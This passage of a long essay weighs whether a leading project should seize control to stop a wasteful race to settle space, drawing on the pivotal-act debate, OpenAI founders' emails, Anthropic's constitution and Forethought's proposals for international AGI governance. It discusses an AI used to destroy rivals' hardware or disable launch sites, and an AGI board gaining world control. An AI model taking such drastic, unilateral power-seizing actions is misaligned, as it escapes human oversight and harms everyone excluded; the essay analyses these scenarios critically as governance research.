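American microbiologists took the last of these routes in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

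If the project and its two rivals voted on disabling the sites, the project would presumably lose two to one. But the principle also applies to the rivals, since one state can launch alone and nobody can undo a launch. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether everyone affected should vote, or only those able to act. A vote among all countries might forbid both the launches and the seizure.

An actor who makes the right correction largely escapes the curse, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to the idea that it afflicts all agents as such. A more serious objection comes from history. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit to some embarrassment that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost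 a vote among the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's concession about the historical record as a reason to reject their conclusion.

Galileo and Ellsberg each acted alone, with good results. "The Unilateralist's Curse" answers that we may remember such successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Both men are also weak precedents for leaders who want to seize power, because neither took control of anybody. They gave people information, which others could check and argue about.

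The draft also warns that the principle can help powerful groups work together. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which would be less dangerous if any boss with doubts walked out. Under a rule that required consulting only those able to act, the great powers could vote among themselves to close space to everyone else.

### The dispute over the pivotal act

AI researchers have debated a seizure of power similar to the one in the example: one AI project uses its AI to stop all the others. They call this a pivotal act, though the term strictly covers any act that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky's illustration is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He thinks no gentle version exists, because anything able to stop every other project permanently has to be powerful, and therefore dangerous.

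Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, agrees with advocates of such plans that AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first success, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first project should therefore attack the others. He thinks that even intending to do so causes harm, because other companies hear about the plan when staff change jobs and start to fear for their property and physical safety. They then race harder and take more risks, since they expect the winner to take everything.

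Planning to seize power also harms the project itself. It has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These people work poorly with outsiders and come to distrust one another as the team grows. Once they have a powerful tool, they feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Critch doesn't mention secrecy, but a project with such a plan would have strong reasons to hide it, and would then lose the outside criticism that might correct its estimates.

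This affects the comparison between an attempt and restraint, which so far has treated the chance of a race as fixed. Suppose a race would destroy 90 per cent of the value. Suppose also that an attempt has an even chance of creating an authority that would realise 70 per cent of the value, and that a failed attempt would destroy 20 per cent of whatever value was left. If a race is 50 per cent likely, restraint realises 55 per cent of the value on average and the attempt 57 per cent. But if rivals learn of the plan and this raises the chance of a race to 80 per cent, the attempt realises only 46 per cent, which is less than if the leaders had never planned it.

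Critch wants humanity to have tools for destroying AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan to build them. A company could instead show neutral, influential outsiders what its systems can do and help them regulate the technology. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he imagines several states and companies each building part of a system that shuts down rogue AI, so that no single institution imposes it. He thinks this would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, though he doesn't promise it would work. Several countries could similarly try to prevent a race in space by each tracking launches and agreeing in advance how to stop an unauthorised one.

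Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the system, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such things are. He is right that a system is coercive if it shuts down computers in a country that never agreed to it, however many governments built it. But if many governments have to cooperate, one group's overconfidence is less likely to set it off.

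Other readers thought Critch expected too much of governments. One commented on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that "humanity should do X" is not a plan when most institutions don't share the concern. Others pointed out that governments knew about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and still hadn't banned it. If collective action isn't possible, a plan to act alone could have all the bad effects Critch describes and still be the best one available.

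The critics of governments also face a difficulty, because governments that lost their chips would treat the project as an enemy and start building new chips. To stop them, the project would have to defeat or control every government on Earth, which is far harder than destroying some hardware once. Disabling launch sites would cause the same problem.

Yudkowsky has since emphasised states. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he distinguishes the predictable force states use under law from other kinds of violence. According to a summary by the podcast Askwho Casts AI, he argues for a global treaty on the specialised hardware behind advanced AI, and thinks shutting down a single company or data centre would not change where the world is heading.

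### What AI developers have said about taking power

In September 2017 the founders of OpenAI were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company. Elon Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have control at first, though he expected it to shrink quickly as the board grew. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI. They answered that he had shown during the talks how much absolute control mattered to him, and that he might decide to keep it whatever he now intended. They thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to, since they could create one that wouldn't.

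OpenAI published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), during a legal dispute with Musk, so it had an interest in making him look bad. But in the email Sutskever and Brockman also admit that they hadn't seriously considered what success would mean for control of the world, because doing so seemed hubristic. They also say they let the prospect of financial returns keep them from pressing Musk about control.

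In this correspondence, Musk feared a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, while Sutskever and Brockman feared one under either Hassabis or Musk. Sam Altman had reasoned in a similar way before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Almost any group can argue that it must get ahead because someone worse will otherwise, and the project's leaders argue this about their two rivals.

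Anthropic, another AI company, has a constitution that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave. The January 2026 version tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if "the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in Abiri, 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*), and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It also counts a takeover by Anthropic or its employees among the most catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic reasons that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing the others' work.

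Under Anthropic's constitution, if Claude becomes convinced that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should treat that conviction as a strong sign of manipulation or some other fault. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule, but Anthropic applies it to an AI, and Yudkowsky was willing to exempt AIs that were well designed.

The rule covers only illegitimate concentrations of power, and the leaders in the example may tell themselves that theirs is legitimate. Abiri, a law professor, points out that the constitution need not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the military. He also objects that Anthropic decided what Claude should value without democratic authorisation. A company can also rewrite its own rules. Sutskever and Brockman's proposal would protect better against this, because it aimed to stop the person at the top from taking power even if he changed his mind.

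### When breaking the rule is clearly better

Suppose that a race will certainly start next year and destroy nine tenths of the value, that only seizing power can stop it, and that the new leaders would rule well and then step down. Seizing power then has the better outcome by definition, so it seems odd for someone who cares only about outcomes to forbid it. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push one person in front of it. He calls it a dodge to answer that humans, with their corrupted hardware, can never be as certain as the case requires. He thinks the world is harsh enough that people can face such situations.

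Comparing policies gives a better answer. In the invented example, a ban that everyone obeyed would prevent 285 harmful seizures and 45 good ones. It would do more good than harm unless the average good seizure did more than six times as much good as the average harmful one did harm. The 45 groups with a good case would get a worse outcome by obeying, but they can't tell from their own conviction that they are among the 45.

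This answer is less convincing if the exceptional case is a catastrophe. In *Pivotal acts means something specific*, an online exchange, one participant argues that people mostly don't make complex systems safe through heroic acts. A nuclear plant depends on many layers of protection, even if a team of firefighters occasionally saves one. The other participant replies that people can't use this generalisation to recognise when an exception has arrived, and that those who rely on it too much will die. On the total view, losing nine tenths of the stars is nearly as bad as extinction, so the reply also applies to a race.

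A firm rule also reassures rivals, who have less reason to launch early if they know that the project will never attack their launch sites. Leaders who judge each case separately, and would attack whenever they felt sure it was for the best, cannot offer that reassurance. But by the time a launch is a year away, the project's leaders have already gained most of this benefit, and breaking the rule may seem to have no downside. If they foresee this temptation, they can put the means of attack under shared control beforehand.

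The rule could also allow an exception when people outside the project are persuaded. One favourable review by a rival state raised the leaders' chance of being right to 56 per cent, and a second, independent review of the same quality would raise it to 91 per cent, so a clearly good case could pass. Defenders of the rule have to accept that it would still block a good seizure that worked only if the leaders kept it secret.

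### Excuses for holding back

People can also deceive themselves about inaction. Leaders who refuse to act avoid danger and blame, and they can feel innocent while others waste the stars' energy. Yudkowsky recognises that his argument depends on which way people are biased. Creatures that overestimated the harm their own gains did to others would need a rule to help themselves more. Without it, he says, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

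The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. When everyone has to agree, one mistaken actor can block something good, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some UN Security Council vetoes are examples. If a good launch treaty needed twenty states to sign, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty would fail about 64 per cent of the time. People who cite the curse against seizing power should therefore also oppose giving every state a veto over the treaty.

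Still, the leaders have more to gain personally from ruling the world than from refusing to. They can also usually change their minds after refusing, whereas everyone else may be unable to take power back from them. Just before a launch, though, refusing is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the probes.

The leaders are probably making excuses if they refuse to seize power but, in the year before the launches, never publish their forecasts or seek a pause, a deal with their rivals, or help from other governments.

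## How much an uncoordinated race for space would waste

The leaders would have to forecast w, the fraction of value that a race would destroy. The usual reason for expecting a high figure is Hanson's 1998 paper. His model explains well why settlers might race, but it is much less useful for estimating how much they would destroy.

### Seeds and oases

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an empty oasis and grows into a colony, which uses the local resources to build and launch more seeds. Seeds can break down or hit dust on the way, so each colony has to choose how long to grow before launching, how fast and tough to make its seeds, and how far to send them.

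Suppose a colony that has grown for a time s has resources R(s) to spend on seeds, and each seed costs C. It can launch R(s)/C of them. If it takes A launches for one seed to survive the flight, the colony can expect to deliver

G = R(s) / (C × A)

living seeds to the next set of oases. Faster seeds cost more, and longer flights kill more seeds. If the new colonies start at a distance x and a time T after the old one, this line of settlers advances at a speed of x/T.

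The model has no property rights in empty oases, because Hanson thinks it would be very hard to enforce them against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Colonies also differ in what they want, act independently, and pass on their habits to their descendants. After enough generations, the colonies at the frontier are descended from those that moved fastest. This happens even if no colony intends it, because colonies that stay at home have no descendants at the frontier.

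Suppose an average of two seeds from each frontier colony survive to found new colonies. Some colonies could launch their seeds a little sooner or send them a little farther, and still pull ahead even though fewer survive. Selection favours this trade until G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, falls to one and there is no growth left to give up. A frontier colony that launches a million seeds would then lose 999,999 of them on average. Colonies would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If the danger is the same in every light year, doubling a seed's toughness can raise its chance of arriving from one in a trillion to one in a million, so a million tougher seeds would produce as many arrivals on average as a trillion plain ones.

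An uncoordinated race for space may waste less than it appears to. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in a hurry take whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take too long to extract. Hanson was trying to explain why we see no aliens, so he wanted a model that fitted a sky full of unused starlight and gas. In his account, a wave of settlers could have passed through our region long ago and left vast resources behind.

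He never estimates what fraction of all resources a race would consume, and his model is compatible with a tiny one. Suppose settlers take a million years to cross the galaxy and use all the starlight given off in that time. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so they would use about one ten-thousandth of its light. A star also turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime, so the loss would be less than one part in ten million of all the energy in the star's mass. But if settlers could quickly convert whole stars into energy, they might burn nearly everything. The amount wasted therefore depends heavily on how fast they can consume a star.

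*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) gives some support to Hanson's idea that speed wins. It models civilisations that arise separately across the universe, and finds that high-speed expansion tends to dominate even if the civilisations that choose it are rare. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now. He also assumes that the cycle from seed to seed is destructive, so settlers can't quickly reuse what they spend on it, which is part of what the leaders would need to show.

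### Racing first and living afterwards

A civilisation that wants to fill the stars with happy people need not lose to "locusts", a civilisation that sets out at the same time and only wants to spread. The locusts put no resources into happiness, but the first civilisation can copy them until there is nothing left to claim, and only then turn what it holds into good lives.

Carrying instructions to create good lives later would barely slow a self-replicating probe. The probe already has to carry an AI, maps of the sky and a huge library of technical knowledge. The instructions might add a billionth to this data, and the data is a small part of the probe's mass, so the extra load might slow the probe by a trillionth. After ten billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four light days. Random differences in the distances between stars would affect its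 arrival time far more.

Selection for faster probes has limited time to work, because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already out of reach, leaving only those within some billions of light years. If the supply of reachable galaxies were unlimited, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them. Probes can also check their instructions against spare copies, so mutations that would make a patient civilisation waste resources to spread faster are much harder to acquire than mutations in a population of animals.

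In an online reply, Hanson agreed that patient settlers who start with a large share of the frontier can end up with a large share of the unburned resources. To do so, they have to compete as hard as everyone else at first, and start using their oases only once they have fallen too far behind to affect the frontier. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control, though it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient person.

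Hanson's own chapter describes a less bleak aftermath than the wildfire comparison suggests. He argues that settlers can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of the resources at oases far behind the frontier to people who stay there, so competition selects only weakly against staying behind. If a few colonists remained at every oasis, all of the oases would soon be well developed. Even if colonists stayed at only a few, their descendants could repopulate the neighbourhood. Regions behind the frontier would then be "lively and full" instead of dead.

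Carlsmith is less confident that good values could compete. He argues in a talk that values such as beauty or preventing suffering may be inherently uncompetitive against the "locust-like" pursuit of growth and power for their own sake. He considers this a deeper threat than the resources competitors destroy by fighting each other. Patience wouldn't help settlers whose values forbid some of the fastest methods. For example, if the most efficient probes ran on minds that suffered, a kind civilisation would have to accept slower ones.

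If locusts took half the stars and did nothing worthwhile with them, half the value would be lost (w = 0.5), even if nobody burned any resources in the race. The leaders could count this loss only if they had reason to think their rivals were locusts, and two ordinary states with space programmes probably aren't.

The argument for patience also leaves open how much everyone would burn as they spread. Settlers who match the locusts' speed must also match their fuel consumption, but they would stop sooner. Taking apart a star system to speed up distant probes makes sense only while there are enough unclaimed stars ahead to make up for what is burned. Fewer of those stars remain as the universe fills up, and settlers have no reason to burn the last galaxy they reach.

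### A contest for the next galaxy

A simple contest shows how rational settlers could burn a lot without being locusts. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, empty one. Each chooses how much of its own half to burn, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total burned. If one player burns c and the other burns k, the first ends up with

0.5 − c + c/(c + k).

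If a player burns slightly more, it loses one unit of resources and gains k/(c + k)² units of the new galaxy for each extra unit burned. It stops when the loss and gain are equal. Since the players are alike, c equals k, so 1/(4c) = 1 and c = 0.25. Each burns half of what it owns and gets half of the new galaxy, the same share it would have got if both had burned almost nothing. Together they destroy half a galaxy out of a total of two, so w is 0.25.

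With n equal players, each burns (n − 1)/n² of a galaxy, and together they burn (n − 1)/n. Ten players burn 0.9 of a galaxy, or 45 per cent of the two galaxies. Very many players burn almost all of the first galaxy, but the second survives, so w never rises above one half.

A richer prize makes the players more reckless but may lower the fraction lost. If the two players competed for a hundred galaxies, each would want to burn 25 but would have only half a galaxy. Together they would destroy everything they own, about one per cent of the total.

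The winners can then burn their new galaxies to race for the ones beyond. Suppose settlers spread outwards in a sphere, galaxies are evenly spaced, and every colony burns all it has to reach the next set of galaxies. Only the colonies founded in the last hop survive, because they have nowhere left to go. If each hop covers a hundredth of the sphere's final radius, the settlers burn 97 per cent of everything in the sphere. With hops of a tenth of the radius, they burn 73 per cent, and with hops of half the radius, about 13 per cent. If they can reach every galaxy directly from home, they burn little besides their home.

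The distance settlers can travel in one voyage therefore matters as much as their greed. In his chapter, Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light years in one voyage, so settlers have to make many stops. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation that spans at least its own star system could launch the colonisation of the whole reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources. Six hours is a representative estimate of the time needed to launch a probe to every reachable galaxy, and their most pessimistic estimate is about eleven thousand years, which is still only a millionth of the life of a star like the Sun. Within a single galaxy, settlers could probably reach every star in one or two voyages, which leaves little time for Hanson's kind of selection.

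### What extra speed costs

In the contest, a player can always gain a larger share by burning more. This assumption is doubtful if the extra resources go into speed, because nothing can travel faster than light and the energy needed rises steeply as a probe approaches that limit. The table shows this for a trip to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. Rest energy is the energy contained in the probe's own mass.

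| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Kinetic energy as a multiple of rest energy | Years behind a light signal on arrival | Tonnes launched per tonne delivered, with a perfect braking rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 278,000 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 25,000 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 2,500 | 45 |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 250 | 141 |

Each extra nine in the probe's speed more than triples its kinetic energy but saves only about a tenth as much time as the previous nine. The last column assumes that a laser or another launcher at home accelerates the probe, which then brakes with a rocket that turns all its fuel into light. Real rockets would need more fuel.

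A defender of the high estimate can reply that a small lead is enough when the first arrival takes everything. A probe at 0.999 of light speed reaches Andromeda about 23,000 years before one at 0.99. That lead is less than one per cent of the journey time, but it would decide who owns the galaxy. Evenly matched racers would therefore keep increasing their probes' speed towards that of light for a while.

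Racers could travel at very close to the speed of light using only a small part of a star's energy. Delivering a thousand tonnes to Andromeda at 0.999 of light speed, with perfect equipment, would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a quarter of a second. With equipment a million times less efficient, it would take less than three days of the Sun's output.

Time also limits how much energy racers can usefully put into a launch. At 0.9999 of light speed, a probe travelling 2.5 million light years arrives only 250 years after light would. A rival who spends more than 250 years collecting energy for a faster launch will arrive later, however fast its probe. For a galaxy a billion light years away, the limit is about 100,000 years, or a hundred-thousandth of a Sun-like star's life. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) similarly predicts that all ambitious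 civilisations will run into much the same practical speed limit, and notes that travelling between galaxies takes far longer than building new spacecraft.

None of this helps much if settlers can convert a star's mass into energy quickly, for instance by feeding it to small black holes, which radiate their mass away. They could then use up the whole star before the time limit ran out. They might also use the energy to send more ships instead of faster ones. If two rivals reach a star at about the same time, the one with more colony ships and armed escorts may win it, and either can always send more.

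How much they would spend then depends on how much an extra ship improves the odds. Suppose each player's share of the new galaxy is proportional to cʳ instead of c. Total spending becomes r(n − 1)/n of a galaxy, and setting r to 1 gives the original contest. When r is 0.1, a player who doubles their spending raises their share relative to their rival's by only about 7 per cent. Two players then spend a twentieth of a galaxy between them, so w falls from 0.25 to 0.025. Nobody knows what r would be for a fight over an empty star system.

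The most worrying possibility is that probes could collect matter as they fly. People or AIs on board could use it to live, build and improve their engines, and would compete for whatever lay ahead. Matter in space is nearly at rest compared with such a probe, so the probe has to accelerate anything it picks up. At 0.99 of light speed, even a perfect engine would have to expel about 13 of every 14 tonnes as exhaust to bring the remaining tonne up to speed. Later settlers would also find the exhaust hard to use. If probes of this kind won the race, they could use up a large part of the matter in the reachable universe, perhaps most of it.

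But a probe loses time if it slows down to collect matter or swerves towards the richest stars. At 0.999 of light speed, a detour that adds one per cent to the journey makes a probe arrive later than one that flies straight at 0.99. An inert probe that takes few resources to build might therefore win most of the contests that matter.

One participant in a 2026 online discussion used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlers would squander most of the galaxy's resources. After looking into the question over the previous year, he lowered his estimate of the probability to about 30 per cent. He gave several of the reasons above, including the poor returns to speed and the small number of hops. He still thinks extreme waste is plausible and that nobody has a strong argument either way.

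### War, defence and threats

Settlers might waste more by fighting than by racing. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that expansion takes far more resources once somebody else holds the sites, and that an arms race makes a civilisation use its resources much less efficiently. It links expansionist empires to Hanson's burned commons. It also judges that the losses from European colonisation on Earth probably outweighed the gains. But if conquest loses more than it gains, settlers who can work this out have a reason to avoid it.

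Conquest between galaxies looks likely to use far more resources than it would gain. An attacker in Andromeda who fires a laser at our galaxy must aim using light that left its targets five million years before the beam arrives. The laser could hit stars, whose orbits are predictable, but not habitats that change course at random. Heavy projectiles could steer towards such habitats, but at 90% of light speed they would give up to 278,000 years' warning, and a defender would only need to nudge them off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake, which would make it visible for thousands of years. Hanson likewise expects that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take more resources than it would gain, although long-range weapons might destroy one with few resources.

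Fighting is more likely when rivals are close together and haven't had time to build defenses, as with groups that leave Earth within a year of one another. A war over the first few hundred stars would be terrible for everyone involved, but it would waste only a tiny part of the reachable universe if the survivors settled the rest. If the war killed everyone before any colony could survive alone, nearly all of it would be wasted, and w would be close to 1. The leaders can't count that danger only against an uncoordinated race, because attacking launch sites could start the same war.

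Defence uses resources even if nobody attacks. Cautious inhabitants of a galaxy would scatter among moving habitats and maintain sensors and lasers in every direction. They would give up dense concentrations of computers, which run faster because signals travel shorter distances. They might also use their energy early, for fear of losing it, instead of saving it for a colder universe in which each calculation would take less energy. Defence might take only a small share of resources, but it would continue to use them after the race ended. Permanently devoting one per cent of resources to defence would lose as much as a race that burned one per cent of them.

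Dividing the stars among rivals could also lose value by limiting how much waste heat their computers can dump. They could dump it into black holes, but the amount of disorder a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass. Two rivals with half the mass each could together dump only half as much as a single owner with all of it. They could avoid this loss by sharing one large black hole, if they trusted each other enough.

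Threats can also change who controls space without any fighting. Suppose a cautious power values winning a galaxy at 3, its rival's winning at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. The rival cares only about winning, which it also values at 3. The cautious power can surrender, wait, or launch an attack with a 60 per cent chance of victory and a 40 per cent chance of mutual ruin. If it waits, the rival gets the same options, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning. The rival would attack, because that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. The cautious power can therefore expect 1.8 from attacking, 1.2 from waiting and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. No resources are destroyed, but the cautious power values this outcome a third less than winning.

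### The range for w

On these arguments, w could take almost any value. If probes need few resources, reach their targets in one or two hops and run on starlight, a peaceful race might destroy less than a ten-thousandth of what humanity could reach. If rivals can keep gaining larger shares by sending more ships, the simple contests give losses of 25 to 45 per cent. A loss above 90 per cent requires either a war that ends everything or a long series of short hops in which settlers can burn whole stars quickly, using more resources keeps bringing gains, and hardly anyone stops early. Each of these conditions is possible, but the known physics of launching probes gives no reason to expect them all to hold together, so low values of w seem more likely than high ones.

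The leaders can't use just the most likely value of w, because a small chance of enormous waste raises the average. Suppose they think a race would have a 30 per cent chance of destroying 80 per cent of the value and would otherwise destroy 5 per cent. Their average for w is then about 0.28. If a race and a successful seizure each have a 50 per cent chance, and a failed attempt loses a fifth of the remaining value, that average is too low to justify an attempt even by a perfect authority. If the chance of a race is 90 per cent instead, an attempt is justified only if the authority would realise at least about 90 per cent of all the value humanity could have had.

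## Whether preventing the race requires a seizure of control

The leaders' estimate of how likely a race is should depend on what they would do instead of seizing power. If they could prevent the race another way, the case for a seizure would be much weaker. The table lists six arrangements that might prevent a race, ordered roughly by how coercive they are.

| Arrangement | Whose consent it has | What it could prevent |
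|---|---|---|
| Treaty on launches | The states that sign | Launches by those states, while they keep their word |
| Standing space agency | Its member states | Secret launches, and disputes over who may go where |
| Coalition that invites others in | Its founders, and later anyone who joins | Launches by members, and by outsiders who depend on them |
| Interim authority with an expiry date | The states that set it up, for a fixed term | A race during that term |
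| Control of launches by one state | At most, that state's own citizens | Most launches from Earth, if rivals can't break through |
| Full world government | Everyone's if states agree to unite, and nobody's if one conquers the rest | A race, and wars between states over the stars |

World government comes last because it would have the most power over people. But a world government formed by agreement among states would have far more consent behind it than a single state's control of launches.

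### Treaties and space agencies

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids any state to appropriate outer space or a celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. A state would break this rule if it kept a star because its probe arrived first, but it might not if it burned the star for fuel and moved on, since governments already disagree about whether mining counts as appropriation. The treaty also gives every state free access to space, so the project's leaders would violate it themselves by shutting their rivals out.

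The Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, points out that the treaty has no enforcement mechanisms. A state can also withdraw with one year's notice, about as long as the rivals in the example need before they can launch.

A treaty to prevent a race would need limits on launches, inspectors to check them and penalties for breaking them. It wouldn't need every country's signature at first, because only a few could launch. In the example, three would be enough. The inspectors would have to look beyond launch sites on Earth, or they would miss a state that built its interstellar probes in the asteroid belt. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, describes how a weaker power might overtake a stronger one by quietly building up industry in space.

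The planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, suggests stronger bodies that could grow out of the United Nations. States could give the UN's defunct Trusteeship Council the job of overseeing space, which would formally give that work the same rank as the Security Council's. They could also create a world space agency, as the British rocket engineer Val Cleaver proposed in 1948. An agency could license and inspect launches, but it would have to rely on its members to stop a state that refused to comply.

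In the long run, Crawford wants a federal government for Earth and eventually for the solar system, which would form gradually and handle only what its members couldn't handle alone. He is replying to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who thinks people are unlikely to become capable of governing the solar system safely and so shouldn't colonise it. Crawford says distance is no obstacle. A message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and five hours to reach Pluto, but in 1787, when American delegates drew up a federal constitution, a message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. This argument doesn't apply beyond the solar system. A radio message would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so a federation would have to settle most of its rules for a colony there before the probe left.

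Some theorists expect world governance to emerge in any case. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, review theories of international relations that predict it within a century or two. Alexander Wendt, for example, thinks that people and states want others to recognise them as equals and that only a world state can guarantee this recognition. He guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to emerge.

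Deudney's alternative proposal casts doubt on the leaders' premise that only a single authority could prevent a race. He would require several separate authorities to agree before nuclear weapons could be used, without putting any of them in charge of the world. Governments could similarly design interstellar probes so that none could launch without codes from several countries.

### How an AI project could end up governing the world

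A world authority might also come about without a treaty or a plan to seize power. Forethought's note on AGI and world government begins with the first project to build AGI, which will have to choose whose decisions the AI should ultimately follow. The obvious answer is the project's governing board, which could change the AI's rules and decide any case they left unclear. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, and sabotage anyone else's attempt to catch up. It would be up to the board whether to give power back, for instance by publishing the AI model.

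This outcome is less likely if progress is slow or if the project depends on outsiders. Other countries might also force the project to share its AI by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. But the leaders in the example may well gain the power to stop every launch before they have considered whether anyone should have it. Governments would therefore need to decide, before the project succeeds, who controls the board.

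Forethought tentatively favours six features for such a project, while noting that other considerations might count against them.

- A government should lead it, because companies' rules aren't designed for political power and a private AGI might make its chief executive a dictator.
- Several governments should share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- Those governments should be democracies.
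- The arrangement should be explicitly interim, because people will be better at designing a world government after more thought and with help from advanced AI.
- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries don't get a disproportionate say. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens, or biological ones in artificial wombs.
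- Countries outside should receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the AI, neglect safety in order to catch up, or bomb the project.

A simple model supports the second feature. Suppose the leader of any one democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If four leaders would all have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, when authoritarian politicians often encourage one another across borders. It also assumes that each of the four governments has a veto.

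The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Each founder would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take over.

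The founders would have to replace the interim arrangement within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The model for this is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. In return for quick agreement on these terms, it promised to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US share at 40 per cent and removed the American company that had managed the system from that role.

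This is good evidence that a dominant state can keep a promise to give up control. But the United States needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and it wanted to use the system to win friends during the Cold War. A project that could disarm everyone would need other countries' goodwill much less, so its partners would have to keep something like the shutdown switches until a new agreement was in force.

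### Leaving most of the world out

The draft treaty's founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Forethought admits that this group is "unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that the choice may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, since the United States is unlikely to hand power to a global democracy.

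It also argues that including everyone would add little to the value of the long-term future. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by 10⁸, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought values larger numbers for their moral diversity, which makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful and that people with different values compromise.

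The first few million people plausibly add more new views than the next few million, but this reasoning holds only if the people included resemble those left out. None of the nine founders is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and adding more Canadians would not add a view that hardly any Canadian holds. Counting in powers of ten also gives the move from one dictator to a junta of ten the same value as the move from 800 million people to all of humanity.

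Forethought adds that most beings whose interests matter will live in the future, so neither a coalition nor a world democracy would represent them. But a dictatorship wouldn't represent them either. If this lack of representation made the difference between a coalition and a world democracy unimportant, it would also make the difference between a dictatorship and a coalition unimportant, and Forethought thinks that difference is enormous.

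Its last argument is that a world democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents thought their country could be governed well by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. This is some reason for concern, but people who want a strong leader at home may be especially opposed to a foreign one ruling the world.

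These arguments are all about the quality of the future. Even if they succeeded, the seven billion people outside the coalition could still object that nobody asked them. The draft treaty promises a fair share of newly valuable resources to countries that stay out of the AI race. That share would compensate them for the stars they lose but wouldn't give them much say in who may settle the rest.

A coalition also has a practical reason to include more countries, because its launch rules bind only its members and can't prevent a race if a country that can reach the stars remains outside. Forethought would invite China to join, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this easier.

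### Control of launches by one state

The United States may soon be able to try something close to what the project's leaders have in mind. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States could then stop others from following it into space.

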